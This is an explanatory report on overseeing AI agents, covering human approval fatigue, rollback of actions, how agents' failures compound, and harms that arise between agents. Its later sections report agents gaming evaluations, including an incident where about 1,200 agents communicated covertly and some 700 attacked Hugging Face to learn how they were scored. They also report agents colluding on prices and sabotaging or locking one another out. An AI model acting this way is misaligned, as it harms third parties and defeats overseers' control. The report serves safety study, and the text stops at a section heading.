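Human approval is a good safeguard only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of them. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of those shown early in a session and about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more requests.

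Anthropic sells the product with the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. They may read plans more closely, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Human reviewers did much better in Yan's study, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who decided on each action separately let through about 40 per cent of those seven, and an automated reviewer let through about 46 per cent. The sessions were short and overreach was frequent, so the participants had less time to get used to harmless requests. A third group, which set rules in advance, let through about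 60 per cent, because they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when asked.

Approval requests are often hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

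Asking reviewers for approval more often can make the problem worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending every action for approval can be less safe than sending only some. This result comes from a simulation, although Anthropic's figures point the same way. Microsoft has argued for referring only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise.

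For the laptops, the manager should get one request for the whole 18,000 euros, with the rejected offers and the cancellation terms. Four requests for 4,500 euros each would take more of the manager's time and obscure the total. The manager should also be able to change the order instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both a simple confirmation and a "return of control" that lets a person alter the details.

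### Compensation and what it leaves behind

Some mistakes will get past both the monitor and the reviewer, so the company also needs a way to undo them. Databases solve a simpler version of this problem with transactions, which either complete in full or leave the data unchanged. A business process that lasts for days can't easily work this way, because it would have to keep records locked while other people need them.

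In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which divides a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. Engineers later applied the idea to web services, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) recounts. A constructed saga for equipping an office might contain these steps:

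| Step | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve 10,000 euros of the budget | Release the reservation | Nothing |
| Order the laptops | Cancel the order | A 200-euro cancellation fee |
| Send a contractor the floor plan | Ask the contractor to delete it | The contractor has seen it |
| Book the installation | Cancel the booking | Possibly a lost slot for someone else |

If the contractor has no free date for the installation, the harness requests deletion of the floor plan, cancels the laptops and releases the reservation. The running total for the laptops should then fall by their price but still include the fee. A better design would check dates before sending the floor plan, and leave any irreversible step until the others have succeeded.

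Programmers can pair each step of a fixed workflow with its compensation. For an agent, someone has to define the compensation for each tool in advance or let a model work it out. SagaLLM, a system for groups of agents, has a model choose the compensating action and its inputs, and *Robust Agent Compensation* warns that a model may invent either. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead writes the compensation into the policy that permits the action. Deng and colleagues likewise want the description of an agent's tool access to include failure modes and compensation strategies. The purchasing agent would then need permission to cancel orders as well as place them.

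Compensation often does not fully restore the original situation. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. The earlier state must be fully recorded, the person or agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A laptop order fails the last condition as soon as the supplier receives it, so cancelling the order can only compensate for it.

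Waghmare and Sufi gave 536 tools draft ratings on a five-level scale from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, which includes disclosure to outsiders. Of the 203 tools rated above R0, 115 were in R4. When one author reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, only 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. A cautious harness would apply their rule and treat any unfamiliar tool as R4.

Undoing an action can also destroy somebody else's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed a different paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased both changes. A method that merged the versions kept the other writer's change, but left overlapping edits for someone else to resolve. When several agents are working, reversing one agent's action may require coordinating with the others.

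*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a harness can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. Restoring the context alone can cause new errors. If the harness cuts the purchasing agent's context back to a point before it ordered the laptops, the agent may order them again. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to limit such repeats.

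*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability, and even fewer current systems can reverse outside effects such as payments. The survey adds that a system must record, at the time it acts, what it would need to reverse the action. For each laptop order, the harness should therefore store the supplier's order number, the cancellation deadline and the approval behind the purchase before the agent takes its next step.

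## Calculating the reliability of several agents together

In the hypothetical office job, the purchasing agent delegates buying the laptops, furniture and network hardware to three sub-agents. Tests can show how often each does its own part correctly, but the company also needs to know how often the whole job will succeed. Testing complete jobs would measure this directly, but it is slow and expensive, so engineers would rather calculate it from each agent's results.

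### Adding, averaging and multiplying

Service computing has rules for this. Zeng, Benatallah and colleagues (2003), in *Quality Driven Web Services Composition*, calculate five qualities of a composed service from its parts:

- The price is the sum of the prices.
- The duration is that of the longest path through the workflow. If two branches run at once and take 37 and 62 seconds, the whole takes 62.
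- The reputation is the average of the users' ratings.
- The availability is the product of the services' availabilities, where availability is the share of time a service is accessible.
- The reliability is the product of the reliabilities of the services on the longest path, where reliability is the share of past requests a service answered correctly and on time.

A program can then choose the best combination of providers that meets an overall limit, such as a total price below 500 dollars. Choosing each provider separately cannot enforce such a limit.

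The reliability rule ignores services that are not on the longest path, although a failed hotel booking spoils a trip even if the booking takes little time. *Automatic Web Service Composition* (2020) multiplies the reliabilities of all the services, including those that run in parallel, because the whole succeeds only if every part does. Under this multiplication rule, three sub-agents that each succeed 95 per cent of the time would equip the office correctly in 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, of jobs.

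Multiplying the agents' individual success probabilities gives the exact probability that all succeed only if their failures are independent. For two agents, that probability is P(A) × P(B given A), and the multiplication rule uses P(B) in place of P(B given A). This is often reasonable for unrelated companies' servers, since a crash at one barely changes the chance of a crash at the other. It is much less plausible for two agents built on the same language model, which may misread the same request in the same way.

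The effect of a wrong assumption depends on how the agents' results combine. In a chain, every agent must succeed. The three sub-agents form a chain even if they work simultaneously, because the office isn't ready if the desks are missing. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents with different subtasks provide no redundancy. Redundancy requires agents to work on the same question. For example, if a second agent checks each order before it goes out, a mistake gets through only if both agents miss it.

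Some designs for redundant agents assume that errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses a vote among several model calls to decide each small step, and its main calculation assumes that calls with different random seeds err independently. On that assumption, if each call is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a majority of five is wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time.

### Two copies of one model

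In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the independence assumption. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. The retail and finance tasks included calculating an order, applying a refund policy and checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code scored both agents, so the results could not come from a model's grading errors.

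The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model, a different model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B) or a model from another vendor (Gemma 3 12B). Each pairing had 6,000 runs. In the table, overlap is the number of runs in which both agents failed divided by the number in which at least one failed.

| Second agent | Second agent fails | Both fail | Overlap | Second succeeds when first fails |
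|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37% | 36% | 90% | 8% |
| Same vendor, different model | 51% | 38% | 74% | 3% |
| Different vendor | 37% | 33% | 79% | 13% |

If two copies of one model had failed independently, both would have failed in 14.6 per cent of runs, and the overlap would have been about 24 per cent.

The overlap is a poor way to compare the pairings, because it falls whenever one agent fails more often than the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also used the odds ratio, which divides the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed by the odds that it fails after the first has succeeded. A value of 1 means no association. The odds ratio was about 780 when both agents used the same model, 130 when they used different models from the same vendor, and 110 when they used models from different vendors. Using a different model clearly reduced the association,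 but changing the vendor as well made no reliable further difference, contrary to one of the registered hypotheses.

A second agent can be less useful even if its failures are less correlated with the first agent's. Ministral's failures were less correlated, but it was also a weaker model, and it succeeded in only 3 per cent of the runs where the first agent failed. A copy of the first agent succeeded in 8 per cent. A company choosing a checker should therefore measure how many of the first agent's mistakes each candidate catches.

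In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can also cause the second's. This cannot explain the whole result, because the association was similar in two further designs where the agents received the task separately. But the models were small and failed more than a third of the time, so the 90 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for other agents. When Grok 4.5 was the first agent, it failed in only 1.7 per cent of 1,901 runs and the overlap fell to 29 per cent. Joint failure was still about 17 times as common as it would be if the agents failed independently.

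### Why a chain gains and a check loses

Suppose two agents each fail on 10 per cent of tasks and their failures overlap by 90 per cent, meaning that both fail on 90 per cent of the tasks that at least one fails. If both fail on a share x of all tasks, at least one fails on 0.1 + 0.1 − x, so x / (0.2 − x) = 0.9 and x is about 9.5 per cent.

| | Independent failures | 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents fail | 1% | 9.5% |
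| At least one agent fails | 19% | 10.5% |
| A chain of the two succeeds | 81% | 89.5% |
| At least one agent succeeds | 99% | 90.5% |

The overlap raises the chain's success rate by about 8.5 percentage points. It also makes the pair a weaker safeguard, because the chance that at least one agent succeeds falls by the same amount. Each change is equal in size to the covariance of the two agents' successes, which is zero if they are independent.

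When agents' failures tend to coincide, multiplying their success rates gives a cautious estimate of a chain's reliability, but multiplying their failure rates gives a dangerously optimistic estimate of how well one agent checks another. A manager who expected the second agent to catch nine mistakes in ten would find that it caught about one in nineteen.

### Votes and debates

Adding more copies helps surprisingly little. If any two of N agents have a correlation ρ between being right or wrong, the vote varies as much as a vote among this many independent agents, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026):

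N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The paper's measured correlations among samples from one model ranged from 0.53 to 0.97. At 0.53, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise that figure above 1/0.53, or about 1.9. The formula is only a guide to accuracy, because *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that two groups with the same correlation ρ can have different error rates when they vote.

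Part of the correlation between agents' errors comes from the difficulty of the tasks. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a Claude model were all wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. A statistical model based only on the difficulty of each case and the accuracy of each language model predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times. A different language model may therefore fail on the same hard cases. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites measurements by Morante and colleagues on more than 300 models, in which errors were most correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even across providers. Buying better models from several vendors may therefore protect less than it appears to.

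Agents can lose what independence they have when they talk to each other. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reflected instead. Debate can still improve an answer, but the agents' agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the answer is right. In the purchasing case, the checking agent should record its verdict before it sees the first agent's reasoning. For a precise rule, such as a spending limit, a check in ordinary code is better still.

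### Bounds without independence

Engineers can also calculate limits that hold however the failures are related. For m agents with success rates p₁ to p_m, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds are:

max(0, Σpᵢ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

A chain's reliability falls to the lower limit when no two agents fail on the same job, because their failure rates then add up. It reaches the upper limit when the other agents fail only on jobs where the weakest one also fails.

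These limits are useful for very reliable agents. If ten agents each succeed 99 per cent of the time, all ten succeed in at least 90 per cent of jobs, which is close to the 90.4 per cent found by multiplying their success rates. But if each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the lower limit is zero. For two redundant agents that each fail 10 per cent of the time, the limits on joint failure are 0 and 10 per cent, so the company can't assume that the second agent catches any of the first agent's failures.

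Testing agents on the same tasks narrows the range of possible joint success rates. Suppose three agents each succeed in 90 per cent of jobs. Based on those rates alone, all three could succeed together in anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent of jobs. If tests show that each pair succeeds together in 88 per cent, then the first agent succeeds without the second in 2 per cent of jobs and without the third in 2 per cent. Even if those jobs never overlap, all three succeed in at least 90 − 4 = 86 per cent. They cannot all succeed in more than 88 per cent, because no pair does.

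Bhardwaj and colleagues generalise this with a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a quantity under linear constraints. Four agents can succeed or fail in 2⁴ = 16 combinations, each with an unknown probability. These probabilities cannot be negative, must add to 1, and must be consistent with the measured success rates for single agents and groups. The program then finds the lowest probability, under these constraints, that all four succeed.

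They applied it to 717 runs with four copies of one model. Because measured rates are uncertain, the program let each rate take any value in a confidence interval. Using the rates for single agents and pairs, it gave a lower bound of 24.55 per cent on how often all four succeed. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the bound to 41.16 per cent.

All four agents succeeded in 53.3 per cent of those runs. An ordinary confidence interval around that figure would have given a floor of about 50 per cent. The linear program is therefore worth using when a company has tested smaller groups together but not the full team. The program also doubles in size with each added agent.

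Fitting a statistical model of the dependence between agents can raise the floor above the true joint success rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents whose single and pairwise success rates exactly matched those of a widely used model, a Gaussian copula. Under the fitted model, all three succeed 39.2 per cent of the time, but the true figure was 33.0 per cent. With 250 runs, the model's nominal 95 per cent lower limit was below the true value in only 36 per cent of trials. With 2,000 runs, this fell to 1 per cent, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong number. The linear program's floor never exceeded the true value in any trial.

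If the company can observe whole jobs as they finish, it does not need to model how the agents depend on one another. Bhardwaj and colleagues update a running score after every job, much as AgentAssay does after every test run, and certify the team once the score reaches a set threshold. If each job's chance of success, given the earlier results, never exceeds the required rate, the score has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching that threshold. Managers can therefore check the score after every job and stop when they like, whereas doing so with an ordinary confidence interval would make it invalid. In one version, with a required rate of 80 per cent, the quickest way for a team to be certified is to complete 26 jobs in a row successfully.

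### Combining guarantees

One agent's output can be correct but unsuitable for the next agent, and success rates don't measure this. Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with the problem by giving each component a contract like ContrAgent's, which guarantees something as long as an assumption holds. If each guarantee ensures that the next component's assumption holds, engineers can derive a guarantee for the whole system.

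*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses an automatic braking system as an example. The perception system guarantees a distance estimate within a stated error. The control system guarantees full braking when the estimate falls below a danger threshold, and the brakes guarantee a certain loss of speed. A machine-checked proof can then show that these guarantees together keep the car from hitting the one ahead.

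Each contract can be supported by a different kind of evidence. Engineers may be able to prove the control system's contract and test the brakes separately. The perception system takes the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be too, whatever the camera reports. The engineers can then focus their tests on the remaining conditions. Vin and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees this way than by testing the whole system with the same amount of computation.

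For an agent A that hands work to an agent B, Bhardwaj and colleagues list four conditions:

- A's output has a form that B accepts.
- A's guarantee and the rules for the handoff together meet B's preconditions.
- A's policies allow nothing that B's policies prohibit.
- B's preconditions still hold after A has recovered from a breach.

In a hypothetical example, one agent collects offers and guarantees that each comes from an approved supplier and shows today's price. A second agent assumes this and places the order. If the first agent replaces a missing offer with last month's quotation, it breaks the fourth condition, and the second agent's guarantee no longer applies. Each agent therefore needs assumptions that the harness can check at the handoff, and test results from situations where those assumptions hold.

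Testers also need to know what happens when an assumption fails. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to errors in its input and combines the results to predict how strongly errors spread through a team. This prediction can help identify the handoff that most needs a check.

The four conditions concern logic, so they don't give a probability for the whole system. Adding the agents' failure rates gives a floor for that probability without assuming independence, which multiplying their probabilities would again require. If three contracts each hold in at least 99 per cent of jobs, all three hold in at least 97 per cent. When the company replaces one agent and keeps its contract, it has to retest only that agent, whereas a floor based on joint measurements would have to be measured again.

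The method is harder to apply to agents than to brakes because the error in a distance can be measured, while an agent's summary of a warranty may omit something that no contract mentions.

### How the arrangement of agents changes errors

How a team of agents is arranged affects which mistakes anyone can catch. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering six benchmarks and nine models. The study kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the computing budgets. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

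| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, with some direct contact between agents | 45.2% |

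The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text in the traces, not how many more tasks fail. A single agent failed 53 per cent of tasks, so no team could fail 17 times as often. Independent teams failed 63 per cent, about 1.2 times as many.

The results vary widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, because agents could research filings, news and operations in parallel. On a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, every kind of team scored below the single agent's 56.8 per cent, and independent teams scored only 17.0. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished. A centralised team split the task among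 three agents, giving one the recipe and another the inventory, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

Teams in which agents checked one another's work, or an orchestrator checked it, made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average. The rate of omitted context was 8.3 per cent in centralised teams, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents. However, *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors quickly reached most of a team when communication passed through a hub, such as an orchestrator, and accumulated more slowly in decentralised teams.

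Kim and colleagues suggest, as a practical rule, that a team of agents is likely to help if a single agent succeeds on less than about 45 per cent of tasks, and to hurt if it succeeds on more. The interaction behind this threshold is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

The rule did not hold for customer service when Yang and Shi (2026) tested it on tau2-bench in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*. They used a team of three agents: an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, one that used the database and one that advised on policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and domain, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a benefit, the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. Without a budget limit,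 it at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The main reason for using several agents was to reduce wrongful changes to the database, but the team did not measurably reduce them.

The team was seriously flawed because its orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, and its database agent carried out only about a quarter of the ordered changes exactly as written. A better-built team might well do better. But *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also found that a single agent matched or beat five kinds of team with the same reasoning budget, unless the single agent made poor use of its context. One purchasing agent and a coded spending check are therefore a sensible starting point for a routine laptop order. Separate agents are more promising for comparing several suppliers' long contracts, which they can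 read in parallel.

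## Finding harmful behaviour that arises between agents

The reliability calculations so far count a job as failed when at least one agent does its part wrongly. But a group of agents can also cause harm even when each does exactly what its contract requires. Neither testing the agents one at a time nor combining their success rates will reveal this.

In a hypothetical example, 200 companies each have a purchasing agent, and at nine o'clock each agent orders a laptop from the same supplier. The supplier processes the orders in the sequence they arrive, 100 every ten minutes. Messages sometimes get lost, so each agent's contract requires it to resend an order once if no confirmation arrives within ten minutes.

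| Time | What the supplier handles | What is waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 to 9:10 | 100 original orders | 100 originals, plus 100 copies that their agents now send |
| 9:10 to 9:20 | 100 original orders | 100 copies |
| 9:20 to 9:30 | 100 copies | Nothing |

The supplier fulfils 300 orders when only 200 were needed. Every agent kept its contract, and the supplier did nothing wrong by filling the orders it received. The companies' spending limits may not prevent the extra orders either, if their ledgers record only confirmed orders.

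The copies also cause other agents to send copies. An agent that places its first order at 9:15 has 150 orders ahead of it instead of 50, so it waits 15 minutes instead of five and resends its order.

A shared order identifier, like the unique key in Song's handoff records, removes the duplicates. The supplier then fulfils 200 orders, although the last one still takes 20 minutes. Both sides have to cooperate, because an agent that generates a new identifier for every attempt will still get two laptops.

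### Three meanings of "emergent"

Jennings applied the word "emergent" to systems of agents in 2000. People use it for three different claims, and each calls for a different response.

Nothing in the evidence on AI agents requires what philosophers call strong emergence. This is the strongest claim about behaviour that arises between agents, that nobody could predict it even with complete knowledge of the agents and their surroundings. Agents are programs, so an engineer with a complete record of their inputs and random choices could in principle replay what they did.

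A weaker claim is that the behaviour can be predicted, but only by running the system or simulating it. The philosopher Mark Bedau called this weak emergence in 1997. The idea fits large populations of agents that keep responding to one another, where no formula gives the outcome in advance.

Often, though, "emergent" only means that nobody foresaw the behaviour. The duplicate laptop orders are an example. Anyone who knew the terms of the agents' contract, the supplier's capacity and the number of agents could have calculated the 100 extra orders in advance. Nobody did, because no single company was responsible for combining those facts.

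Checking each part on its own misses all three kinds. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise between controllers that all work as designed, and concludes that checks on components cannot replace checks on the system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, likewise argues that organisations must govern the whole system of interacting agents.

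### How agents affect one another

Agents can affect one another without communicating if they share a resource. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. As in the laptop queue, congestion gives each agent a reason to ask more often, which adds to the congestion.

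*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies a slower case, in which four agents share an electricity reserve. Each is told to keep its own supply running, but none is told to preserve the reserve. The agents take too much of the electricity they will need later, which the paper describes as self-defeating. The problem is visible only in the sequence of all four agents' withdrawals, not in any single response.

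Similar agents also tend to do the same thing at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one software project, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. That did little harm, but if 200 purchasing agents all picked the same supplier at once, they would create a queue.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in trading. It split each agent's trade into a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. Adding agents averages out only the part of the remainders that is independent between agents. Across seven models and 64 trading scenarios, the variance that no number of agents could remove was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The statistical evidence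 is weaker than it would be with 21 independent pairs, because all the pairs come from the same seven models.

Whether this similarity does harm depends on the information the agents receive. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues gradually replaced random traders with agents. When the agents had sound information, prices followed the true value more closely as the share of agents rose. They then gave every agent commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. In a market of only agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. A single agent that believed the commentary would also have traded badly, but the agents' mistakes all pushed the price the same way, whereas the random traders' mistakes had largely cancelled out.

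Errors can also pass from one agent to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents that settled on a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared.

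Finally, agents adapt to what others do. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each with the same wholesale cost and instructions to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. To prove collusion, an investigator would need to show that the price stays well above cost, because competing sellers with equal costs should also end up charging the same price.

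In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different language, without knowing about the others. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of 120 runs, sometimes after one agent had won by force, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Each agent had a reasonable goal, so a reviewer who read one contract at a time would have approved all three.

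### Markets and larger populations

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents bought and sold real goods on behalf of 69 employees over a week and closed 186 deals. People with stronger models got better results, and those with weaker models did not notice. In the simulated Magentic Marketplace, sellers' agents could manipulate buyers' agents. A purchasing agent that passed every test with honest, equally capable sellers might therefore still overpay in a real market without its owner ever finding out.

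Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three small models to write strategies for games in which private and common interests conflict. The instructions favoured either the player or the group. Each model described its strategy in words and then turned it into code. Because the code runs without calling the model again, the researchers could simulate groups of up to 256 players.

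In one game, n players harvest a shared stock. Each round, a restrained player takes 1/(2n) of it and a greedy player takes 1/n. If everyone is restrained, half the stock remains and grows back completely. If half are greedy, a quarter remains and grows back to only 62.5 per cent of the original level, and the stock keeps shrinking in later rounds. If all are greedy in the first round, nothing remains to grow back.

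In one of the other two games, players contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. In the other, they contribute to an effort that prevents a disaster only if at least half of them take part. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of more successful users. The table shows the total benefit at the end of the simulation, scaled from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best).

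| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65 | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 57 | 23 |
| Shared stock | 91 | 15 |

In the groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well with the shared stock in groups of four whatever its instructions, but in groups of 64 it reached only half the possible benefit, even when every player had instructions to favour the group.

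The games are much simpler than a real market. Players have two choices, cannot communicate and never rewrite their strategies, and users care only about results. Willis and colleagues present the findings as signs of risk, not as forecasts. Still, a test with four agents would have given a badly misleading picture of how 64 behave.

### Which failures need more than one agent

Some failures in multi-agent systems do not arise from interactions between the agents. The best-known classification of failures in these systems is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025). Six experts read 150 traces from teams of agents and derived 14 types of failure. Three annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88 using the final definitions, and a language model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

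| Category | Share of labelled failures | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | An agent repeats steps (15.7%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning (13.2%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | An agent checks the result wrongly (9.1%) |

A lone agent can do all three things in the last column, including the one listed under misalignment between agents. Only two types, withholding information from another agent (0.85 per cent) and ignoring another agent's input (1.9 per cent), clearly require a second agent. Some of the other types may also involve another agent, such as acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking (6.8 per cent). But *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) found similar guesswork in 900 traces, where models assumed how a database was organised without checking.

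Cemri and colleagues concede that some failures stem from the models, but argue that design matters more. With the same model, clearer roles raised one team's success by 9.4 per cent, and an extra check against the overall objective raised it by 15.6 per cent. These gains show that better design helps, but not that contact between agents caused the failures, because a single agent might benefit from the same check. The models are also old, mostly from the GPT-4o generation.

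Later classifications look more closely at communication. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorts failures into 16 themes, such as giving incomplete information or moving before confirming the layout of a puzzle. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same habits occur in successful ones. Annotators may also disagree about the main problem in a trace. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which reduces MAST to four categories, reports a kappa of 0.62 for annotators' agreement on the main category.

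A comparison gives better evidence than a label. Let h be the average harm when one agent works alone, and H(N) the harm when N agents work in contact. The interaction then adds:

H(N) − N × h

Suppose a purchasing agent sends a duplicate order in 2 per cent of its solo runs, so 200 solo runs would produce about four duplicates. If 200 agents sharing a supplier produce 104, the interaction accounts for about 100 of them. The solo runs must use the same model, instructions and tools as the shared runs, or the difference may have another cause.

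Anthropic compared decisions made by single agents with those made by groups of four. The task was to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. In the groups, the facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. The model and the facts were the same in both conditions, so the groups' lower accuracy must come from how the agents shared and weighed information.

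Another comparison shows how easily an apparent group effect can shrink. Anthropic had 45 agents look for software vulnerabilities while sharing a forum. They found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, so the group appeared to find three times as many per token. But about half of the group's finds were in parts of the software that the separate agents had not searched. In the parts that both searched, the two methods were roughly equal.

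### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unplanned cooperation between agents began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another. METR, an evaluation organisation, later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

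Some of this needs no group. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible, through an unintended flaw in the benchmark, and they were already looking for ways to cheat before they found the others. But contact changed what happened next in at least three ways:

- The agents divided the work. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments during its active periods, and the recipients often passed parts of their work on to others.
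- Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Other agents recruited them for this, sometimes under considerable pressure.
- Participation spread quickly. Of 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined it, although agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their tasks.

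METR judged that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone, but acknowledged that this is hard to know without further experiments and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. During the period METR examined, the group did not find the general method of cheating it was looking for. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

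The 90 per cent rate is also weak evidence about agents in general. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that an agent was unlikely to find the others unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been unusually easy to persuade. For the evaluation, OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks.

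Some separate evidence suggests that groups of agents can behave worse than their members. Anthropic reports that teams of agents found less ethical but more effective solutions, even though each agent had received alignment training. Developers rarely test for this. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent tests in the documents that developers publish with new models.

### Testing and watching a population

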